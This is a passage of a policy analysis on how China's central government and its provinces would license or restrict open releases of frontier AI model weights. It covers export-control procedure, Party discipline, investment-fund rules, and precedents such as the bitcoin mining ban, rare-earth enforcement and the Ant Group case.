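The Measures still appear to be in force. China Justice Observer's *Measures for the Administration of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (2009)* lists them as valid, and Global Trade Alert's database entry *China* gives no revocation date. Guangdong province's guide for applicants is better evidence, because it cites them alongside the 2023 version of the catalogue. Later revisions of the catalogue, such as the July 2025 one described in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, change what needs a licence but not who issues it. The legislature has since revised the Foreign Trade Law, effective March 2026, so the ministries may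 update the Measures to match, but they apparently have not done so yet.

The Measures don't apply to military technology or to several kinds of dual-use technology. If the state moved frontier models into its dual-use regime, where MOFCOM itself decides on licences, the provinces would lose their role in licensing them.

### From classification to licence

As with the interim registration, the lab first has to decide for itself whether its model is in the catalogue, because the 2009 procedure starts only when a company files an application. A lab whose model ranks near the global top ten might decide that it falls just outside. It might also argue that a free upload is not an export, because the Regulations define exports as transfers through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. The ministries evidently disagree, since they have proposed a licence for open releases.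 But if a lab asked its provincial department for advice, a lenient official could say over the telephone that it didn't need to apply. MOFCOM would then have no file to inspect and might notice only when the weights appeared online.

At this step the centre depends on the threat of punishment. Under the Regulations, a company that exports a restricted technology without a licence can face prosecution, lose its permission to trade abroad, or pay a fine of one to five times its illegal income. A fine based on income is a weak threat when the model is free to download, so a founder would mainly fear prosecution. Some smaller companies have been cautious even without a clear rule. The founder of an AI startup told 财联社 that before the October draft, companies had to judge the limits for themselves and often held back abroad to avoid risk.

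According to the Guangdong guide, a lab that does apply enters its application on MOFCOM's national platform and sends three paper copies to the provincial commerce department. The department can ask for corrections if the file is incomplete or unclear, and the Measures set no limit on how often. A slow office can therefore delay a release without refusing the application. MOFCOM staff can presumably see the electronic application from the first day, but only if they check the platform.

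A company might also try to choose its licenser by making a subsidiary in a friendlier province the exporter, since the Measures assign an application to the province where the exporter is located. Zhipu, for example, has subsidiaries in several provinces. The national platform would make such a move fairly easy to spot, at least for a famous model.

Within five working days, the commerce department passes the file to the science department, which has 15 working days to have experts assess the technology. They consider whether the export would endanger national security and whether it fits national policy on science and industry. Under the Guangdong guide, the company has to submit only the application form and whatever the form requires for this stage. If the technology is a state secret, the company also needs a separate clearance first. The experts may therefore have to judge a model largely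 from its developer's description. Qualified people with no ties to the local labs might also be hard to find in Hangzhou.

A lenient science department could choose sympathetic experts, but it must send the result of their technical review to MOST at the same time as it informs the commerce department. The central government can therefore learn of a favourable review before the province issues anything.

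The commerce department then does the trade review, for which Guangdong allows ten working days. It considers whether the export fits trade policy and promotes exports, whether it fits industrial policy and helps the economy, and whether it complies with China's international commitments. Of the six criteria in the two reviews, only one concerns national security, while four partly concern whether the export would benefit Chinese trade, technology or industry. An official who wanted to approve a release could therefore find plenty of support in the Measures.

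The official's ordinary work may also encourage leniency. Guangdong's applications go to the division for trade in services, which presumably wants that trade to grow. At MOFCOM, by contrast, the Bureau of Security and Control issued Announcement 48.

If both reviews are favourable, the commerce department issues a letter of intent, valid for three years. The company may not hold substantive negotiations with a foreign partner until it has this letter. After signing a contract, the company submits a copy, a list of the technical documents it will export, and proof of both parties' legal status. The department then has 15 working days to check that the contract is genuine and decide on the licence.

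The ministries designed these steps for something like the sale of a manufacturing process, but an open release has no foreign partner or signed contract. Depending on how strict it is, a provincial office could reject the application for missing documents or accept the text of an open-source licence as the contract. The central government would have a record in either case, because MOFCOM prints and numbers the forms for both the letter and the export licence. The company must also enter the contract details in a national database before it collects the export licence.

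Each province reports the previous year's licences to MOFCOM by 31 January. A licence issued in February could go unmentioned in these reports for almost a year, so annual reporting alone would be a poor safeguard. MOFCOM and MOST can also inspect the provincial offices. Under the Regulations, officials who abuse their powers or neglect their duties face discipline or prosecution.

Signing a licence therefore exposes a provincial official personally. Unlike a mayor, a licensing official could not later claim not to have known about the release. Many officials would probably ask MOFCOM before deciding on a politically sensitive application, since that would be safest for them.

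### Who would issue an automatic licence

Companies complete the interim registration on MOFCOM's national platform without any of these reviews, and Announcement 48 names no provincial office. MOFCOM's spokesperson told companies with difficulties to consult MOFCOM or MOST. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within four working days, whereas the ordinary procedure allows 45 working days for its two decisions.

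But Guangdong's applicants use the same national platform for ordinary licences, so the platform alone doesn't show that MOFCOM has excluded the provinces. Provincial officials may be able to see the new registrations too, although they have no decision to make about them.

MOFCOM has not said who would issue the automatic licences it proposes for open releases. According to 玉渊谭天, companies now want clearer operating guidance.

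The Regulations contain no automatic licence for technology exports. Restricted technologies need a full licence. For technologies outside the catalogue, the exporter only registers the contract, and the ministry has three working days to complete the registration. An automatic licence for a restricted technology would combine the legal form of a licence with something close to the speed of registration. The ministries will probably have to amend the Measures or write a separate procedure, and could arrange it in several ways:

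| Who issues the licence | What a province could do | How the centre could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial commerce department | Delay it, or question whether the release qualifies | Instruct the province to refuse |
| MOFCOM, on its platform | Nothing formal | Refuse the licence itself |
| The platform, automatically on filing | Nothing formal | Change the rules or the software before the lab files |

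Whether the provinces or MOFCOM issue export licences hardly matters to a lab while the centre favours open releases. It would matter if the centre decided to restrict them, because MOFCOM would need Zhejiang, Beijing city and Shanghai to carry out the new policy if the provinces issued the licences, but could tighten the policy without their help if it issued them itself.

### ByteDance's application in 2020

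The best-known application under the 2009 Measures came from ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok. On 6 August 2020, President Trump signed an order that would ban transactions with ByteDance after 45 days. A second order, on 14 August, required the company to sell TikTok's American business. Microsoft and Oracle were interested in buying it.

On 28 August, MOFCOM and MOST revised the export catalogue. Clifford Chance notes that this came three weeks after Trump's first order. One new restricted entry covered technology that uses data analysis to push personalised information to users, which fairly describes TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Another covered interactive AI interfaces. A day later Cui Fan, a trade scholar, told Xinhua that ByteDance should consider whether to suspend its talks. The company promised to comply with the new rules.

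In mid-September, ByteDance turned down Microsoft and proposed a partnership with Oracle and Walmart. It said this plan would not transfer any algorithms, but on 24 September it announced that it had applied to Beijing city's commerce bureau for an export licence and was waiting for a decision. That week, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily had argued against approving the deal.

If the bureau received the application on the day of the announcement, its 30 working days ended around 11 November, allowing for the national holiday. The bureau never announced a decision. American courts had meanwhile blocked the government's attempts to ban the app, and President Biden revoked Trump's first order in June 2021.

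The catalogue entry on personalised recommendations outlasted the deal. MOFCOM's draft of December 2022 kept it and listed the techniques it covered in more detail, though the draft proposed to narrow the restriction on AI interfaces to those for Chinese and minority languages. When American politicians again pressed for a sale in 2023, MOFCOM's spokesperson said China would oppose a forced sale and any export of technology would need approval. In September 2025, after talks with American officials in Madrid, a deputy head of the CAC said the Chinese government would review the export of TikTok's technology. Beijing city's bureau had no visible part in either statement.

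The central government made a licence necessary in the middle of the negotiations, and it very probably also controlled whether ByteDance would get one. The bureau received the papers, but there is no public record of how it handled them. It may have asked MOFCOM for instructions or waited until the deal collapsed.

The ByteDance case is weaker evidence of how a city would behave if it disagreed with the central government. ByteDance was selling under American pressure, and Beijing's city government had no obvious reason to want the sale. A lab that applied to publish its own model would want the licence, and its local government might want it too.

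### A Hangzhou lab applies to publish a model

Suppose the revised catalogue has taken effect and a hypothetical Hangzhou lab wants to publish a model of 2.5 trillion parameters. The model is above the size threshold, so the lab can't plausibly claim it needs no licence. If the ministries have kept the automatic licence that 财新网 describes for future open releases, the lab should get one within days of applying, whatever Zhejiang's officials think of the model.

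Now suppose that MOFCOM has withdrawn automatic licences for models of this size but left the 2009 procedure in place. If every office uses all the time it has, and the lab submits its open-source licence as the contract on the day it gets the letter of intent, the case runs as follows:

| Step | Latest date | What the centre receives |
|---|---|---|
| Lab applies on the platform and on paper | 5 July | Electronic application |
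| Commerce department forwards the file | 12 July | Nothing new |
| Science department completes its review | 2 August | Result of the review, sent to MOST |
| Commerce department issues the letter of intent | 16 August | Nothing new |
| Commerce department issues the licence | 6 September | Contract details in the national database |
| Zhejiang sends its yearly report | 31 January 2028 | List of licences issued in 2027 |

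The lab would wait nine weeks, and its rivals might publish better models in the meantime. A province that wanted to help its lab would hurry, and the Measures set no minimum time for the reviews. If Zhejiang finished everything by Friday 9 July, the lab could upload the file that evening. MOFCOM would have had less than a week to notice the application and object.

If MOFCOM had sent no instruction, Zhejiang's approval would be lawful and nobody would have defied the centre. It would still be a failure of control if the leadership had expected the province to be strict. The most realistic way for a province to weaken a central policy on weights through licensing is probably to apply general criteria generously when the centre has not made its wishes clear.

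Suppose instead that MOFCOM phones the department on 6 July and tells it to refuse the licence. The department belongs to the provincial government, which MOFCOM cannot command, but MOFCOM delegated the licensing power to the department and can withdraw it. To defy the ministry, the director would have to sign a licence against an explicit instruction. It would be far easier to ask for the instruction in writing, or to propose that the lab publish a smaller version of the model.

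While Zhejiang and MOFCOM argue, however, the lab has no licence and must keep the weights private. A licence requirement thus reverses the usual effect of delay, and bargaining helps the lab only if it ends in an approval.

The lab could still upload the model weights without a licence, so no office in Zhejiang could prevent their release by refusing to issue one. China's Administrative Licensing Law lets a higher authority revoke a licence that officials granted by abusing their powers, but revoking it after publication would be too late to keep the weights from the public.

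### Provincial internet regulators

Provincial branches of the CAC also examine AI models, under separate rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public in mainland China a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion must file it through the provincial branch. The branch checks the documents and tests the model's answers, then sends the file to the national CAC for approval. A company whose app merely uses another firm's approved model usually registers only with the provincial branch.

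These rules exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, and uploading a file to an American hosting site isn't in itself such a service. A lab could therefore publish weights for a model it had never filed, and filing a model would not give the lab permission to export the technology. The tests also deal largely with what a chatbot says, including on forbidden political subjects, rather than with what people abroad might do with a copy.

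A provincial branch could pressure a lab by delaying approval of its next chatbot. That might help the centre punish an unauthorised release, but it would not help a province that wanted to protect one.

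## How the centre disciplines cities and provinces

A licensing director who wanted to ignore a call from the commerce ministry would need the province's Party leaders to protect him. The centre appoints those leaders. If they protected a lab that defied an order to withhold weights, the centre could replace them, have them investigated, or restrict the funds through which their governments invest.

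### Who appoints local leaders

Every province and city has a Party secretary, who outranks the governor or mayor. According to Asia Society's *Provincial Leaders* (2024), the Party's Central Organization Department vets and approves all officials of deputy-ministerial rank or above. This includes every member of a provincial Party standing committee, the 11 to 13 people who run the province. The Party secretary of the provincial capital normally sits on that committee, as Hangzhou's does. The centre therefore has the final say on who leads Hangzhou, even though the city takes its daily instructions from Zhejiang province.

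| Post | Holder | In the Politburo? |
|---|---|---|
| Party secretary of Beijing city | Yin Li (as of 2024) | Yes |
| Party secretary of Shanghai | Zhang Guoqing (from 7 December 2026) | Yes |
| Party secretary of Zhejiang | Wang Hao (as of February 2026) | No |
| Party secretary of Hangzhou | Liu Fei (as of July 2026) | No |

These posts often lead to higher ones. Li Qiang ran Shanghai before he became premier. Zhao Yide became Hangzhou's Party secretary in 2015 and was running Shaanxi province seven years later. The Party will choose its next Politburo at a congress in 2027, so an ambitious local leader could lose a lot by quarrelling with the centre over one company's model.

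Some local leadership teams are closer to the centre than others. Bulman and Jaros found that between 1996 and 2013 the standing committees of Beijing, Shanghai and the other two provincial-level cities had more members with central ties than most provincial committees. Committees in economically dynamic provinces tended to have more locals, because outsiders find such places hard to govern. By that pattern, a lab in Hangzhou, Zhejiang's capital, would have more natural allies in its provincial leadership than a Beijing lab would. But Xi once ran Zhejiang and has promoted many officials from there, so leaders with local roots aren't necessarily distant from him.

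### Does a Politburo seat give a city more say?

The Party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai sit on the Politburo, where they meet the national leaders regularly and can object to a policy in person. They also outrank the commerce minister, which suggests a Politburo seat gives a city more say.

Sheng (2009), in *Provincial Leaders in the CCP Politburo, 1978-2008*, argues that giving provincial leaders Politburo seats is mainly a means of central control. National leaders held nearly 85 per cent of the seats over those three decades and decided which provincial leaders joined them. They tended to choose the leaders of rich coastal provinces, which were most able to act independently. A provincial secretary with a seat is easier to monitor and has better prospects of promotion. Of the 26 who had finished their provincial posts by October 2008, 14 (54 per cent) moved up to powerful national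 positions, compared with 14 per cent of secretaries without a seat.

The comparison can't show that a Politburo seat made provincial leaders obedient, since the centre may give seats to people it already trusts and plans to promote. Tax records do fit Sheng's argument, though. From 1995 to 2004, provinces led by a Politburo member sent more revenue to the centre than otherwise similar provinces, without getting larger subsidies in return.

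A city whose Party secretary sits on the Politburo can therefore probably resist a ministry more easily, but has less room to resist the top leadership. If MOFCOM issued a withholding order on its own authority, Beijing's Party secretary, who has a Politburo seat, could delay it more easily than Hangzhou's could. If the Politburo had approved the order, his membership would bind him to it.

Shanghai is now an extreme case, because one of the State Council's own leaders is responsible for whether the city obeys it. CNA's *China's Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing will serve as Shanghai party chief* (2026) reports that Zhang will remain vice premier while holding the city post. He could take a Shanghai lab's complaint straight to the State Council, but he could hardly claim that the city had misunderstood a central order.

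### Investigation

Zhang got the job because his predecessor, Chen Jining, was placed under investigation. On 24 November 2026, Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) announced a case against Chen for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws". The Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) is handling the case with its state partner, the National Commission of Supervision, which covers all public officials. Chen is the fourth member of the current Politburo to fall from power. Two years earlier, Asia Society had considered him a serious contender for the Politburo's Standing Committee.

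There is no sign that Chen's case is related to AI. Bishop (2026) writes in *Another Politburo member goes down*, a newsletter on Chinese politics, that no outsider knows the cause. Local leaders who see a colleague fall without an explanation can't tell what behaviour to avoid, so they probably become more cautious about everything.

A case usually begins with a complaint, an audit, or testimony from a suspect in another case. Central inspection teams also visit every province at least once in each five-year Party term to interview officials and collect accusations. To open a case against an official as senior as Shanghai's Party secretary, the CCDI needs the Party leadership's approval. Investigators can then hold the official for months without access to a lawyer. The Party may expel him, and prosecutors can take over if they suspect a crime. The last Shanghai secretary to be investigated,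 Chen Liangyu, was removed in 2006 and later sentenced to 18 years in prison. A Hangzhou Party secretary was removed in the same way in 2021.

Officials can also be punished without taking bribes. Under the Party's disciplinary regulations, a leading official who waters down a central decision faces anything from a warning to expulsion if the consequences are serious. One who refuses outright to carry out central policy in the place he governs loses at least his Party posts. The regulations call the lesser offence "giving discounts" and "making workarounds". In July 2026 Hangzhou's Party committee used the same words when it promised to carry out Xi's instructions without either, according to *市委十三届十一次全体会议举行* (2026), the city's official account of the meeting. The committee also promised to do all it could to build an open-source ecosystem, which is compatible with the first promise as long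 as the centre favours open source.

Cities have their own discipline commissions, which could in principle protect local leaders. Edin found in the 1990s that monitoring bureaus answered to the governments they monitored. This is less true today at the top of Beijing city, because the centre approves the head of the city's commission. The *Beijing Daily* (2026) reported on 12 November that the centre had approved Qin Bin for the post.

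Xi is still tightening discipline. In late October 2026 the Central Committee adopted a resolution on "full and rigorous Party self-governance", and Xi headed the group that drafted it, according to Xinhua's *Xi plays decisive role in drafting CPC leadership's resolution* (2026). The *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) puts attendance at 162 full members. The Party had elected 205 in 2022, and purges probably explain most of the difference.

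### Rules on local investment funds

The centre can also discipline cities through money, though this works more slowly. *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (杨, 2025) reports that China had more than 2,000 government investment funds in mid-2024, managing about 4.5 trillion yuan, and that many of them had crowded into the same industries. State-linked investors also supplied over 80 per cent of the capital in private equity and venture capital. Whoever controls state investment therefore has leverage over most startups that need money.

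In January 2025 the cabinet issued its first national guidance on these funds, the State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025). The main provisions for cities are these:

- Provinces and cities may approve their own new funds, but counties and districts need permission from a higher government.
- A government should not run two funds in the same field.
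- No government may set up a fund in order to attract companies from elsewhere. The State Council also encourages funds to relax or drop the condition that companies invest part of the money locally.
- Officials may not interfere in a fund's individual investment decisions.

The third provision is aimed at the kind of competition that six cities engaged in over Zhipu. The fourth applies to government departments at every level, so it could protect a lab as well as restrain a city. A ministry that told a city's fund to sell its shares in a disobedient lab would break the State Council's guidance, unless the State Council made an exception.

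The NDRC and three other departments followed in January 2026 with trial measures on where the funds may invest (2026). Each province now draws up a list of the fields its funds should concentrate on and files it with the NDRC, and in principle can change it only once a year. Funds must examine even encouraged industries carefully before investing, to avoid "blindly following the trend". Existing funds that don't fit the rules must adjust and then leave when their term ends. With a few exceptions, funds may not trade in listed shares, so a city could not easily use one to support Zhipu's share price after bad news.

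Under companion rules, the NDRC evaluates the funds every year, and 60 per cent of the score depends on how well a fund follows national policy, according to Caixin Global's *China overhauls state investment rules in push for tech efficiency* (2026). This is the provision the centre could most easily use against a city that sheltered a lab, by counting investment in a lab that had defied an order as a failure to follow policy. At present the rules cover which industries a fund chooses, not what a company publishes.

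In June 2026 the State Council went further and barred counties and districts, in principle, from setting up new funds, according to *从扩规模到提质量* (王, 2026), an analysis by the rating agency Dagong. A district like Shangcheng in Hangzhou would find it hard to start another fund. It is less clear whether the rule covers the districts of Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, which rank higher.

The rules also leave gaps. They apply to funds that governments set up through their budgets, so a state-owned company such as Zhuhai's Huafa can probably still buy shares with its own money. Provinces file their lists with the NDRC but don't need its approval. Zhejiang has no reason to leave AI off its list while national policy encourages AI.

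Since August 2024 the State Council's Fair Competition Review Regulations have barred local governments from giving particular companies subsidies or tax breaks without a basis in national law or State Council approval. Hangzhou's reward of up to 50 million yuan for foundation models is open to any developer that qualifies, which makes it easier to defend. The regulations also allow exceptions for policies that promote scientific progress, if no workable alternative would harm competition less and the policy has a time limit. Officials at the same level of government review these policies, so a city largely judges its own subsidies.

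No published study seems to have measured how these rules affected AI investment, but the available figures show no sudden drop. Hangzhou's state investors bought into Zhipu about two months after the January 2025 guidance, and government-linked investors made more than 140 AI deals that year. The stricter 2026 rules are too recent to judge.

### Xi's question and the local response

In July 2025 Xi complained at a national conference on cities that local governments always proposed the same projects: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). The *People's Daily* printed the question on its front page, a signal to every local leader. About two weeks later the NDRC published drafts of its fund rules.

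Local governments could fairly reply that their investment had followed earlier central calls for it, as analysts cited by Chinascope noted at the time. A month after Xi's question, the State Council published its "AI Plus" opinions, which again urged the whole country to adopt AI. Adopting AI differs from building an AI industry, but a local official who wants a new data centre can say it serves either purpose.

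Cities formally adopted the new rules but kept investing. Xiamen's city government (2025) had already done so in May 2025, when it issued a policy that cites the State Council's guidance and directs a fund of 5 billion yuan towards biomedicine, AI and low-altitude aviation, three of China's most fashionable industries. In Zhejiang, the provincial government issued its own version of the guidance, and the city government of Jiaxing (2025) wrote fund regulations that cite both documents.

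Zhejiang kept promoting AI, and its work report for 2026 made it a key task to seize the lead in the field and build the best possible open-source ecosystem (金 and 夏, 2026, *拥抱AI 相逢未来*). The province's larger core AI companies took in 583 billion yuan in the first eight months of the year, 26.9 per cent more than a year earlier. On 5 November, three weeks after Announcement 48, Hangzhou's mayor told visiting foreign officials, "If you believe in AI, choose Hangzhou!" *一场“人机共舞”背后，杭州如何打开18国友城市长的AI新期待？* (张 and 周, 2026), a local report of the event, lists more than a billion downloads of Alibaba's open Qwen models among the city's strengths.

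Zhejiang is not defying the centre by developing AI. Xi asked whether every province should develop AI, which implies that some should, and Zhejiang is an obvious candidate. The centre also helps to pay for it. By 金 and 夏's figures, 54 companies and institutions in Zhejiang received national computing vouchers worth 408 million yuan, or 37 per cent of the national total. A campaign that discouraged weaker provinces from copying Hangzhou would leave Hangzhou with fewer competitors. The campaign is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing city, Shanghai or Hangzhou would respond to an order that hurt them.

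### Punishment after the fact

The fund rules and the campaign were designed to curb spending, which continues for years. If a city wastes money on a data centre this year, the NDRC can mark its fund down and limit what it builds next. A model release takes place once, and most of these tools are far too slow to catch it:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Moonshot opens its API for Kimi K3.1 Pro and then uploads the weights | About 12 days |
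| The centre replaces Shanghai's Party secretary, 2026 | 13 days after announcing the investigation |
| The centre permanently replaces Shanghai's Party secretary, 2006–07 | About six months |
| The NDRC evaluates a fund | Once a year |
| A fund that breaks the 2026 rules closes | At the end of its term, possibly years later |

Slow punishment can still prevent a release if people expect it. A Party secretary who believes that a forbidden upload would end his career has good reason to call the lab beforehand, and the recent purges make that belief plausible. But the secretary is the one threatened, and the lab's managers may not tell him their plans. Removing him after the upload would not undo it and would serve only to frighten other cities. The fund rules would give the centre even less leverage over DeepSeek, because no city fund is known to own any of it.

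## What happened when earlier central orders hurt local interests

How much a Party secretary fears being punished for a forbidden upload of model weights depends partly on how earlier central orders turned out. The results of four such orders varied widely: the ban on bitcoin mining, the campaign against illegal rare-earth mining, the crackdown on Ant and Alibaba, and the order that Meta give up the startup Manus. The orders differed in how many people had to obey, how easily the centre could detect evasion, what the localities lost and who enforced them.

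### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles and earn new coins. Their main running cost is electricity, so they go where power is cheap. Sichuan's hydropower stations produce more electricity in summer and autumn than the area can use. In July 2019 the province decided to set up zones for industries that would use this surplus, according to Caixin's *The Fall of China’s Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021). At one site, 80 employees looked after 80,000 machines. Mines like this created few jobs, but they paid for power that would otherwise have been wasted.

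In April 2021 China still had 46 per cent of the world's bitcoin mining. On 21 May a State Council committee announced a crackdown, citing financial risks. Inner Mongolia, where miners mostly used coal power, had already begun its own. According to The China Project's *China’s private cryptocurrency sector effectively quashed after Sichuan mining ban*, it shut down 35 mining companies between January and April, after being the only region to fail a central review of energy use the year before.

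Sichuan, which had surplus clean power, moved more slowly. It told miners they could stay until September, which would have let them use most of the rainy season, according to the South China Morning Post's *Sichuan takes lenient stance on bitcoin mining amid national crackdown*. In early June its energy bureau asked state power companies how a shutdown would affect the local hydropower business. Then, on 18 June, the province told the power companies to cut off 26 mines within two days. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* reports that most of these mines had permission to operate in the province's own zones. Officials had once praised nine of the 26 as model enterprises, according to Feng and Borak's *Bitcoin dreams dry up in China*.

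It is not publicly known why Sichuan gave up its September deadline. The province closed the mines four weeks after the central announcement, which is quick for a government shutting down a profitable industry but slow compared with the time it takes to release a model.

A large Bitcoin mine is easy to close because it needs a high-capacity grid connection, which a state power company can switch off. Small mines are much harder to find. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) tracked miners through location data from mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power. China's recorded share of global Bitcoin mining fell to almost zero in July and August 2021, rose to 22.3 per cent in September and was 21.1 per cent in January 2022.

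The Centre doubts that anyone could have built so many hidden mines in a month. It thinks a good number of miners kept mining through the summer behind foreign internet proxies, then became less careful once they felt safe. If so, the ban was always less effective than it appeared from the summer figures.

The Centre's data also suggest that roughly 44 per cent of China's April mining survived in September. They imply that the worldwide network ran at about 149 exahashes per second in January 2021 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle). If the total was similar in April, China's 46 per cent share was about 69 exahashes per second. In September its recorded figure was 30.5. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the unnamed insider's claim in Global Times' *China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining* (2021) that at least 80 to 90 per cent of capacity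 had closed or moved abroad.

*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), an industry estimate, puts China at 12.2 per cent of world Bitcoin mining in mid-2026, behind only the United States and Russia. China's share has fallen by almost three-quarters since April 2021, although the estimates for the two dates are not strictly comparable. But the network is now so much larger that 12.2 per cent of it is about 115 exahashes per second, more than China had before the ban. Newer machines compute many more hashes with the same electricity, so Chinese miners may still be using less power than they did then.

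Much of the remaining mining is probably in Xinjiang, according to supply-chain sources cited in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025). In a November 2025 Reuters report reposted by LexisNexis, a miner there said that a lot of the region's energy cannot be sent elsewhere. Sichuan had the same reason to welcome miners in 2019. Local officials in Xinjiang may be tolerating the mines, or they may not be finding them.

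Enforcement continues, but its scale is uncertain. In December 2025 a former mining executive claimed that the authorities had shut down at least 400,000 machines and that the Bitcoin network had lost about 100 exahashes. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the loss at about 20 exahashes.

The central government also tried to hold local leaders responsible for mining. In September 2021 the NDRC added the ban on new projects to the criteria for judging how well local governments save energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The NDRC barred anyone from promoting mining as part of the "digital economy", a label that had helped local officials justify it.

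One local leader had tried to hide a cryptocurrency mine. Xiao Yi was Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, when the city made a $1.69 billion deal in 2017 for a "supercomputer" centre with two companies, one of them a German bitcoin miner, according to TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country’s crypto mining ban* (2021). The mining used a tenth of the city's electricity, according to Shen's *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison*. Prosecutors said Xiao had ordered departments to produce false statistics and reclassify the power use, VOI's *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison* reports.

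In August 2023 a Hangzhou court sentenced Xiao to life in prison. He had also taken more than 125 million yuan in bribes, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023), so the sentence doesn't show how an official who protected miners but took no bribes would be punished. Much of what he did also came before the 2021 ban. A mayor could not hide an open release of model weights the way Xiao hid the mining.

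### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. The central government has tried to regulate the industry since 2006, according to CWR's *Rare Earth Black Market*. Many of the deposits are in poorer inland areas where local governments put growth first, according to BRINK News' *China Is Moving Rapidly Up the Rare Earth Value Chain*. Small operators needed little more than chemicals, pipes and a pond to mine the clay hills of southern China, so there were many mines and they were hard to police.

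By the early 2010s, after a two-year campaign against illegal rare earth mining and smuggling, the government admitted that both were still common. Nobody knows the exact size of this trade. Criminal groups handled as much as half of China's rare earth output before 2010, according to Xataka On's *Rare Earth Elements Are So Expensive*. An industry estimate for 2014 put smuggled exports at 40,000 tons, compared with 28,000 tons of recorded exports, according to China Economic Review's *Rare earths still plentiful despite crackdown on smuggling operations*. If that is right, about 59 per cent of China's rare earth exports that year were smuggled.

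Central policy had helped make smuggling profitable. Export quotas and taxes kept prices abroad above those at home. An analyst quoted in *China’s rare earth industry will look very different in 5 months* said the domestic price in 2014 was on average 36 per cent below the reported export price. At those prices, someone who bought at home and sold abroad could gain 56 per cent before other costs and bribes. The centre removed the export quotas in 2015 but kept caps on production, so miners who exceeded the caps still had to sell in secret.

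The mining brought local gains but also damaged the land. In 2012 the city of Ganzhou, in Jiangxi, needed $5.8 billion just to repair it. By then the miners had taken most of their profits, and an official who had allowed the mining might well have moved to another post.

The centre made more progress by reorganising the industry. It first merged producers into six state-backed groups. In 2021 three of those became China Rare Earth Group, and since 2024 only that company and China Northern Rare Earth have been eligible for mining and smelting quotas, according to Sanderson's *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026). In 2025 the ministries extended the quotas to imported ore. The centre could now set production through two companies instead of policing many small mines.

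In return, Ganzhou's state-owned rare-earth company received about a fifth of the shares in China Rare Earth Group, as much as each of two large central companies, and the new group put its headquarters in the city. Local leaders therefore gained when the national company did well, which probably made them less willing to protect its illegal competitors.

Reorganisation and police work together brought most of the rare-earth trade under control, according to *How Beijing Tamed a Lawless Industry and Gained Global Influence* (Bradsher, 2024). They didn't stop local authorities from protecting polluters. In *The hidden costs of China's rare-earth trade* (Los Angeles Times, 2019), villagers in Guangxi complained that state-owned miners could be worse than illegal ones, because they polluted with the support of local authorities. The government was still running a campaign against smuggling in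 2025.

Some of the mining also moved abroad. Global Witness' *Myanmar's poisoned mountains* documents that production of heavy rare earths grew rapidly in Myanmar as Chinese mines closed. Myanmar supplied 52 per cent of China's imports of rare-earth raw materials in the first ten months of 2025, according to Sanderson.

The central government took well over a decade to gain control over rare earths, and thousands of tons left the country illegally each year in that time. Enforcement that slow would not work for model weights, because a single upload would defeat an order to withhold them.

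### Ant, Alibaba and Hangzhou

Ant Group, the Hangzhou payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, was due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It planned to raise at least $34 billion, more than any company before it, and investors valued it at over $300 billion. In late October Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. On 2 November four central agencies summoned him and two Ant executives, and regulators published draft rules that would force online lenders to put up more of their own money. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing there, and Ant suspended the one in Hong Kong.

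Hangzhou lost a great deal when the central government stopped Ant's listing. Many of Ant's employees lived there and owned shares, and the listing would have given them money to spend or invest in local startups. When Ant offered to buy back some of its shares in July 2023, it valued itself at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its value before the planned listing. Neither the city nor Zhejiang province is known to have protested in public. The listing was stopped even though the national social security fund, a central government body, also owned shares in Ant.

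The national market regulator then fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021, 4 per cent of its 2019 domestic sales, for pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms. The company accepted the penalty and said it would comply. The centre did not have to rely on Hangzhou to enforce its orders, because it was dealing with only two companies and both needed licences and good relations with regulators.

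In August 2021 the Party's discipline commission announced that it was investigating Zhou Jiangyong, the Party secretary of Hangzhou. Within days the city told about 25,000 officials to check themselves for business conflicts of interest. When the Party expelled Zhou in January 2022, it accused him of supporting the "disorderly expansion of capital", the official phrase for the growth of technology giants. In July 2023 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for taking bribes worth about 182 million yuan. Ant denied rumours that Zhou's family had bought its shares before the planned listing.

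Zhou was convicted of bribery. The Party's wording can be read to mean that he was punished for protecting Alibaba, but there is no public evidence that he tried to block or delay any order against either company. His case may still have frightened other officials. A Hangzhou leader asked to plead for a local technology company today would probably remember that the Party treated closeness to such companies as part of Zhou's offence.

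A company owned by the Hangzhou government later bought 10 per cent of Ant's consumer-lending unit, under a plan that the national banking regulator's Chongqing office approved at the end of 2022. An earlier plan for Cinda, a central state company, to take 20 per cent fell through in January 2022. In July 2023 the central bank announced a fine of 7.1 billion yuan for Ant and signalled that the campaign was largely over.

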